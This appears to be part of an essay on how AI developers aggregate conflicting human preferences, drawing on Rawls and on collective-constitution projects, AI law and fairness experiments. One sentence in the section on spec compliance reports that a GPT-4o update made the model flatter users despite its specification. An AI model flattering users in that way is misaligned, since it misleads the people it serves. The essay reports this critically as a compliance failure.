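The rule protected minorities by leaving disputed matters out. Some participants wanted the model to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and others wanted the reverse. Neither statement won enough support across the two groups to enter the constitution. That was fair to both sides, but a model still has to answer when a user asks about a case where the common good and individual rights conflict. Its answer depends on the remaining principles and on whatever it learned elsewhere in training. The trained model showed less social bias than one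 trained on Anthropic's own constitution and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. These results give little evidence of how it treated the disagreements that the rule had removed.

Two years later, OpenAI tried a different method in *Collective alignment* (2025), recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec. A reasoning model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and the researchers compared the two sets of rankings.

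People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. The biggest gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An average of 80% could mean that everybody agreed with most of the rankings. It could also mean that four-fifths of the participants agreed 90% of the time and the rest only 40%, since

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.8.$$

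The people in the second case would have good reason to think that somebody else had written the Spec for somebody else.

The comparison is also partly circular. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on data related to human preferences probably influenced how the ranker read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from what the ranker had learned about people's tastes rather than from the text. Participants all had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population. If each participant counted equally, US residents had about eight times their proportionate weight.

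The researchers looked for improvements to the Spec in two ways. In the first, a researcher drafted changes after reading participants' rankings and reasons, and a model checked whether the reasons supported the changes. In the second, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants' rankings. If closeness was measured by average agreement, the second procedure is a version of the average objective. It would keep a change that raised group A's agreement from 80% to 90% and cut B's from 80% to 60%, because the average would rise to 84%.

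Under both methods, OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decision about what to adopt. They weighed public preferences against safety policy, products already in development and risks that participants had no reason to consider, such as large-scale political persuasion. They were less likely to change rules that stood higher in the hierarchy. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to OpenAI's release notes, the Spec's September 2025 update included improvements from this process.

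There are good reasons for a review of this kind, since a person who ranks four answers to a request for erotica isn't thinking about how to keep erotica from children. But the procedure sets no level of public support above which OpenAI must adopt a change, so a participant can't work out what would have made her view prevail. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

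The project concentrated on widely shared preferences and left opinions that divided people to future research. OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that later work could define several defaults for people with different values. Several defaults would help with sexual content, where adults can choose for themselves, but less with criticism of conspiracy theories, because what a model tells one person about vaccines can affect her neighbours.

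Even a much larger consultation can leave this problem unsolved. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions that the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many hoped for more time outside work. An aggregation rule matters most when people want incompatible things. Hopes like these are useful to know about, but they rarely conflict, because one person's free evening takes nothing from anyone else.

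### Recording disagreement in the text

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording disagreement in the constitutions of national AI models, using Denmark as an example. Each provision would be labelled settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is settled if nobody seriously objects to it after discussion. A contested provision has a main version and one or more minority versions, with a record of who proposed each and why. An underdetermined provision leaves a question open until the model is in use, for instance because different countries' laws conflict.

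To keep the contested label rare, whoever proposes it would have to show that the disagreement persists after people have the relevant information, concerns values instead of facts, and belongs to an identifiable group. The committee that writes the main version would also write the minority versions, since a separate team might write them less well. A model could then present all the versions, use the main one unless a particular setting called for another, or refer the matter to a human.

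Such a record would help a group that keeps losing. If B's position were the minority version in edition after edition, anyone could see the pattern and ask whether the process was working. Collective Constitutional AI dropped divisive statements from its constitution, so readers couldn't see such a pattern from that text alone.

In Beltoft and colleagues' simulation of their process, the constitution remained stable even when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-intentioned people held three-quarters of the committee's seats. Stability therefore depends on choosing the committee well. The simulation can't show whether real minorities would be satisfied if the text included their views but the model followed the main version by default.

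### Whether models follow their specifications

A specification that models did not follow would fail the publicity condition, however well written it was. Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge some difference between their specifications and their models' behaviour. Anthropic promises to report departures from the constitution in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models. OpenAI usually writes its Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, so part of the text describes planned rather than current behaviour.

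OpenAI lists other causes besides delay. Training can accidentally teach a model something the Spec forbids, and no training process can cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave badly in new situations. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 may be an example of accidental teaching, since it made the model flatter users even though the Spec tells models not to be sycophantic.

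OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported early test results, which showed progress on a broad range of scenarios but also areas that needed work. In March 2026, the company released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. According to OpenAI, newer models comply with the Spec more than older ones. It attributes most of the rise to real improvement and a small part to judging old models by rules written after their release.

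A few examples per rule can show whether a model has broadly learned the rule, but not whether it follows the rule equally well for everyone. Suppose a model complied in 95% of English conversations and 70% of Hindi ones, and Hindi made up 2% of the test. Overall compliance would be 94.5%, so hardly anyone would notice the gap. Publishing compliance by language and type of user would give group B much more useful information.

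Outside researchers have found that compliance is worst on hard choices. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, which compared how models trade one value against another, found that OpenAI's models broke OpenAI's Spec several times as often in scenarios where different models gave very different answers. The models that judged compliance often disagreed about what the Spec required, so some of these failures may come from gaps in the text, where two careful readers could reach opposite conclusions.

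OpenAI's work on collective alignment describes its Model Spec as inherently underspecified. Where the Spec permits several answers, something else in training has to select one, possibly a reward model trained on pooled preference comparisons. In that case, the unpublished rule for aggregating those comparisons has the most influence on the questions that the Spec leaves open.

### What the law requires

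The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closest to requiring disclosure of the aggregation objective. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document their main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the model is designed to optimise. A regulator could reasonably read this as covering how a company weights conflicting preferences. But the documentation goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, and those bodies must protect trade secrets. Businesses that build on a model get a shorter account of its abilities and limits.

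The public gets a summary of the content used for training, which mainly covers sources such as websites, licensed collections and users. A company could publish a complete list of its sources without disclosing that one group of raters had twenty times the weight of another.

American states have concentrated on other problems. A 2024 California law requires developers to post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources and kinds of data. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act also deals with severe harms. Much of this information is public, which is not true of the technical documentation the EU requires, but none of these laws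 requires a developer to explain how it handles disagreement between raters.

Companies have voluntarily disclosed little about the workers who produce and label their training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they reveal about their models. In its first edition, in 2023, companies earned 17% of the available points for information about these workers, such as where they live and how much they are paid. The average overall score rose to 58 out of 100 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025, with training data among the weakest areas. Even full marks on labour would show only who the raters were, not how the developer combined their answers.

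Confidential documentation has some value, because an EU regulator could use it to discover that a developer's rule was unfair and order changes. But it doesn't satisfy publicity, because the people living under the rule still wouldn't know what it was. To meet Rawls's condition, a developer would have to publish at least a short statement of whose judgements it collects, how it weights them and what it does when they conflict. This statement wouldn't reveal the model's code or the raters' identities.

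### Who should write the rules

One could argue that a good specification makes most of this unnecessary. Someone who buys a lift ticket doesn't need to know how the engineers settled their disagreements if the lift meets a published safety standard. Similarly, if a specification settles how a model should treat people, and tests confirm that the model complies, users can judge the result directly. OpenAI points out that a public text helps people tell a bug from a deliberate feature. That answers part of group B's complaint, since its members could see whether their poor answers came from a mistake or from a policy. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking for himself, also values publication because it lets outsiders see what a company is aiming at and respond.

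On this argument, who wrote the text doesn't much matter. Rawls asks whether free and equal people would accept a principle, not who drafted it. A company could write fair rules and give honest reasons for them, even where a parliament might write unfair ones.

The argument works for behaviour that the specification settles, such as hateful content, which it bans, but fails where the text allows several answers, and those are often the cases that divide people. It also depends on users being able to share the company's reasons. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the Spec's goals. It deserves credit for saying so, but a member of group B has no particular reason to accept a worse answer to protect OpenAI's reputation.

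Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that authorship matters in its own right. He uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully. Social media companies have written detailed rules, hired professional moderators and offered appeals, and Meta set up an Oversight Board that issues reasoned opinions as a court does. These steps made moderation less arbitrary, but they didn't justify a company having such power over public debate. Abiri writes that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship," and he thinks the same is true of AI constitutions.

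Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to OpenAI's Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders can only send comments. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic hasn't said who must approve changes to its constitution, though he thinks it is too early to make the text hard to amend. A user who relies on a rule in either document has no assurance that it will still be there next year.

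Where a company can't explain every answer, Abiri regards stable principles in plain language as a credible substitute, especially if people affected by important decisions also get a short statement of reasons and an impartial review. Those additions would help a rejected tenant more than either specification would. But Abiri also wants public institutions to help make the rules, through binding law or joint regulation, and the people affected to be able to challenge those rules.

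His argument is strongest for models that help run public services, where citizens already expect to have a say, and weaker for a chatbot that recommends recipes. It also rests on what people believe rather than what they could justify to one another. The public might trust a popular company with an unfair rule, which Rawls would object to even if nobody complained, or distrust a fair rule because a company wrote it.

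Before the public can write a specification, somebody has to decide who takes part and how to settle disputes. As Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge, that person can't get authority from a process that doesn't exist yet. They also distinguish consultation, where the organisers may ignore what they hear, from arrangements that give participants real power. By that distinction, collective alignment was consultation. An elected assembly would have a much better claim to speak for the public, but it would still need a rule for combining its members' views. If it adopted the average objective, it would choose model X, as a company using that objective would.

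## Whether the people who lose under a known rule come to support it

Suppose a developer announces that it uses the average objective and then releases model X. Group B's members now know that their satisfaction is 1 because group A's 10 gives X a higher average than any model that would have suited group B better. They might accept this, put up with it or try to undermine it. Rawls predicts that people in their position will rarely come to support the rule, and he counts this against utilitarianism. His prediction is about human psychology, so experiments can test parts of it.

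### How a principle wins support

Psychological stability, or people's support for a principle they know they live under, matters to Rawls because even fair arrangements tempt people to cheat. Someone can often gain by avoiding her share of the work while others do theirs, and she has even less reason to do it if she suspects that others are avoiding theirs. Hobbes relied on a powerful sovereign to prevent this, but Rawls thinks a shared sense of justice can prevent it too.

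People are similarly tempted to exaggerate when an AI is trained on their own reports. A developer could publish its rule with less risk if people supported the rule enough to report honestly.

Rawls explains the sense of justice with three psychological laws. Children come to love parents who evidently love them. Later, people come to like and trust others who evidently do their part in a fair joint activity. Finally, people who see that just institutions benefit them and those they care about come to want to uphold those institutions. All three laws describe reciprocity, a tendency to answer in kind. People respond to benefits, but above all to other people's evident intention to do them good.

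Rawls argues that his own principles fit these laws well because they secure everyone's basic liberties and allow inequalities only where the worst-off also gain. To test utilitarianism, he rewrites the second law for a utilitarian society. People would have to develop friendly feelings towards others who do their part in schemes publicly known to maximise average well-being. He doubts the losers would do so, especially if the better-off won their advantages by arguing that the average would rise. Some groups might acquire little or no desire to act justly.

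A utilitarian society would therefore depend on its losers identifying so strongly with other people's gains that they accepted lower prospects over their whole lives. Rawls thinks such strong sympathy with a whole society is rare. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, hoped that as civilisation advanced, people would come to want for themselves only what also benefited others. Rawls replies that someone with this desire would be following something like the difference principle rather than maximising average utility, since the average can rise while some people lose.

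The laws are hard to apply to chatbot users, who mostly do nothing for one another. Group A's members don't intend to help or harm B when they compare two answers, and B's members never meet them. B could be grateful to the developer for a better model, but customers rarely feel they owe loyalty to a company's principles because its product is good. Rawls's account of resentment probably applies more easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also holds that people tend to resent institutions that take unfair advantage of them. B's members could resent a developer that knowingly traded away their interests, even if they had never expected goodwill from it.

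### Self-respect

Rawls adds an argument from self-respect, by which he means a person's sense that her plans are worth carrying out. People usually need others' respect to have it. When a society arranges its inequalities so that everyone benefits, its members publicly show that they value one another's aims. Rawls grants that a utilitarian society needn't regard the losers' aims as trivial, but he argues that people who are already worse off will find it harder to believe in their own worth when the public reason for their position is that others gain more.

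A utilitarian can count this harm too. Suppose that knowing the rule takes $d$ points of satisfaction from each member of B under X and costs nobody anything under Y. The average for X becomes

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (1-d) = 8.2 - 0.2d.$$

This falls below Y's 7.4 only if $d$ is more than 4. If the damage is smaller, maximizing the average still favors X, and B's members lose self-respect as well as good answers.

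The argument could apply to losses that don't strain anyone's commitment. A woman who keeps getting stereotyped answers about her career may lose little from each one but still resent what they imply about her. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rawls bases self-respect largely on equal citizenship, including equal political liberties, fair opportunities and enough resources to be independent. Someone who has all of these doesn't obviously lose her standing because a chatbot company has given other customers priority. The argument is stronger if her government knowingly uses X to decide her benefits claim.

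### Truces and moral education

People can comply with a rule for years without supporting it. In his later work, Rawls wanted a just society to have "stability for the right reasons", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with a modus vivendi, or truce between conflicting interests. People keep a truce because breaking it would leave them worse off. Rawls wanted them to uphold just institutions out of a sense of justice, so that they would continue to do so even if they gained the power to get better terms. He originally argued that people would come to value acting justly for its own sake. Later he thought it was enough if their various religious, philosophical and moral views each gave them reasons to act justly.

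If B's members stay with X only because every rival is worse, they have at most a truce with the developer. Rawls calls a society of this kind a private society. Its members treat institutions purely as means to their own ends, and the institutions last because enough people calculate that they would lose something by changing them. His model is the competitive market, which fairly describes how people choose chatbots. Few would expect customers to have better motives, and Rawls's demand that people support institutions for the right reasons applies to the basic structure of society.

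Some utilitarians think Rawls underestimates what education can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their reply that people have for centuries restrained their own interests and accepted limits on their liberties for the sake of their religious beliefs. They argue that people with the right upbringing could make similar sacrifices for the general welfare. The comparison shows that moral motives can be very strong, but it is inexact because many believers expected God to reward their sacrifices, whereas a utilitarian society offers its losers only the knowledge that others have gained.

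Rawls also holds that moral teachers should give reasons as far as their pupils can understand them, and that the pupils should later be able to see that they would have chosen the same principles under fair conditions. A sense of justice should not be a mechanism that people in authority install to serve their own interests. This would rule out a developer training its chatbot to persuade users that they should be content with X, but it would not rule out honest utilitarian teaching. Rawls admits that anyone who thinks the parties in the original position would choose the principle of utility will see obeying it as an expression of autonomy. His objection to a utilitarian upbringing therefore depends on his earlier arguments about what the parties would choose. Only his factual claim that most people can't be brought up to feel that much sympathy is independent of those arguments.

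### Judging a compromise from outside

A good test of Rawls's prediction would involve people who know the rule, know they lose under it and can stop cooperating. Most experiments meet only some of these conditions.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose the "best compromise" between three groups of equal size. In one scenario, a health department can cut the cost of a medical visit by \$101 for two groups and \$1 for the third, or by \$51 for all three. The unequal proposal has the higher sum of benefits (203 to 153), but the equal one has the higher Nash welfare, which is the product of the benefits (132,651 to 10,201). Where the two measures favoured different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the higher Nash welfare.

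Philosophers call agreement-based approaches like this contractualist, but the result doesn't specifically support Rawls. In the medical example, maximin would also pick the equal proposal, and so would maximizing the average subject to any floor above \$1 and up to \$51. The word "compromise" may also have steered people towards an option that gave something to everybody. Adding and multiplying often pick the same proposal, too. They differed in less than 1% of the scenarios Moore and colleagues generated with benefits of 1, 51 or 101, and in about 17% of those with benefits drawn at random from the whole range.

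The study measures the stated judgements of participants who belonged to none of the groups. None of them had to accept a \$1 benefit so that others could have \$101. Their judgements suggest what outsiders would consider reasonable to ask of the losers, but the losers might feel differently. Asking a language model instead wouldn't help much, since the models' judgements diverged from people's in important ways.

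### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, came closer to Rawls's set-up. They ran five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The other three members were computer players, though in most of the studies participants believed these players were human. Some fields had many trees and others few. The participant decided whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose before they knew their own field, as if behind a veil of ignorance, and others chose afterwards.

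In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off, with odds about two to nine times those of people who knew their position. Attitudes to risk explained little of this. In the first study, they accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51%. People gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices made for other reasons. Even so, this is evidence against the view that people favour the worst-off behind a veil simply because they dislike risk.

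After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The informative choices come from participants whose original rule had helped them but would now leave them without help. In the second study, these participants kept that rule at the following rates.

| Original rule | New position | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their position |
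|---|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | Advantaged | 66% | 30% |
| Collect the most trees | Disadvantaged | 29% | 33% |

The left-hand column of percentages fits Rawls's prediction. Two-thirds of the people who had chosen the rule that helps the worst-off kept it when it no longer helped them, compared with fewer than a third of those who had chosen the rule that gives the highest total. Only 96 people in this study chose behind the veil and then stood to gain by switching, so the percentages are uncertain.

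The right-hand column is less favourable to Rawls. Among people who had known their position from the start, about a third kept their rule when it turned against them, whichever of the two rules it was. If living under a rule that helps the worst-off were enough to win people's support, more of them should have kept that rule. This may be partly because they had originally picked whichever rule helped them, and went on doing so. The veil seems to have mattered because it led people to choose for a different reason. Among those behind it who had a motive to switch, mentioning fairness raised the odds of keeping the original rule almost fivefold. This is some evidence for Rawls's view that moral reasons make support last, but it suggests that support depends on how people chose the rule as well as on what the rule requires.

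Chatbot users are more like the people who knew their position. A Hebrew speaker, for example, knows which language she uses and never chose an aggregation objective without that knowledge. Publishing the maximin objective might therefore win less support from well-served users than the 66% suggests.

Two of the smaller studies point to other limits on the veil's effect. When participants knew that the rest of their group were computer players, the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off, but it had no clear effect on whether they kept their rule. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and relied on bar charts, the veil had no clear effect on either outcome. People may need to hear a principle in words before they treat it as a matter of fairness. If so, a developer that published only charts of each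 group's satisfaction would inform people without giving them much of a principle to support.

All five studies measure a choice with money at stake, followed by a stated endorsement. The second choice was hypothetical, and no participant had to keep cooperating under a rule they disliked. In the basic version, participants could lose only part of a bonus of at most £1.50, whereas Rawls was concerned with losses that last a lifetime. Participants could choose only between helping the worst-off and maximising the total, so the studies can't show whether they would have preferred to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

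### Working under the rule

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports experiments that asked groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland to agree on a rule for distributing income before they knew their own shares. They could maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a floor (a guaranteed minimum income), or the average with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 78% chose the average with a floor, ten groups chose the average alone and one chose to maximise the lowest income.

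Discussion raised the share of participants who ranked a floor first from 58% to 70%. Many wanted to protect people from destitution without discouraging work. The groups agreed less on how high the floor should be. North American groups set it at around \$11,000 a year on average, slightly above the poverty line of the time, while Polish groups set it at almost \$20,000. A student in one of the groups that chose the rule with the highest average income remarked, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom." The student had agreed to the rule while dreading its worst result, and Rawls doubts that people can make this kind of agreement in good faith.

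In 28 of the experiments, the students then had to earn their income. They corrected spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and the researchers taxed the higher earners to bring the others up to the floor. The students went through three rounds of work, pay and redistribution. Some groups had chosen their own rule without knowing what the work would be, while ten had a floor imposed on them without discussion.

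Support for the floor barely changed. Of 105 people who worked under one, 68 ranked it first before the work began and 66 at the end. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tracked the satisfaction of 101 people, of whom 21 finished more satisfied with their rule than they had started, 18 finished less satisfied and the rest did not change. Neither the people who paid tax nor those who received transfers turned against the rule, which is a modest success for a principle that requires the better-off to give something up.

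Output is the closest these studies come to measuring continued compliance. The researchers deducted the taxes, so nobody could evade them, but anyone who resented the rule could work less. The table shows the average number of mistakes people corrected.

| Group | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their rule, paid tax | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Chose their rule, received transfers | 3.7 | 5.4 |
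| Had the rule imposed, paid tax | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Had the rule imposed, received transfers | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The people who received transfers worked much harder by the end if their group had chosen the rule, but no harder if the researchers had imposed it. Someone who stayed below the floor gained nothing by correcting a few more mistakes, because the transfer would have brought her up to the floor anyway. Her extra effort did reduce what the others had to pay, which fits Rawls's idea of answering in kind.

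Choosing the rule may not have caused the difference. The groups with an imposed rule missed both the discussion and the vote, and talking together might have made people friendlier. Frohlich and Oppenheimer consider this but doubt that it explains the whole difference. Output in the first round was almost the same whether or not a group had chosen its rule, so discussion had no immediate effect on how hard people worked. But only 21 people received transfers under an imposed rule, and a larger experiment might find a smaller gap.

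The groups that had a rule imposed on them are the closer comparison for AI training, because users almost never choose the aggregation objective. The result is partly reassuring for a developer that sets a floor, since people in these groups did not reject a reasonable rule just because somebody else had picked it. They were less satisfied than the other groups at first. The gap narrowed by the last round, but the satisfaction figures cover only 15 of these people at the start and 42 at the end, so the change may partly reflect who answered.

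Most of the evidence about working under a rule concerns floors, so it is a weak test of Rawls's main prediction. To show that the average objective is less stable, the researchers would have needed to compare people at the bottom under a floor with people at the bottom under the average alone. The groups were also small enough for everyone to know who benefited from their work. One group shared its earnings equally because five people in a room could trust each other, but a member ruled out doing so among fifty million people, and a widely used chatbot has at least that many users.

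### When people learn that a model disfavours their group

None of these experiments involved a real model whose developer had overridden the participants' preferences. OpenAI's collective alignment project didn't follow up with the people who were outvoted.

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) includes a scenario that comes closer to testing this. Respondents imagine asking a language model about family values, then learning that a friend received a very different answer, one that fits the friend's culture better. They say how fair it is for one culture's values to dominate a model's answers, and whether letting users select their cultural context would make it fairer. This measures stated opinion about an imagined case. Someone could call the model unfair and still use it happily, or call it fair because she has never received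 a bad answer that mattered.

A more direct experiment would give members of a poorly served group the same answers but different explanations. Researchers could tell some participants that the model has a fault, others that the developer maximises average satisfaction, and others that it does so while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. If Rawls is right, people who hear about the average alone should support the rule least. To measure compliance as well as opinion, researchers could then ask all participants to rate answers for the next round of training, and check whether those who knew they were losing exaggerated their ratings more.
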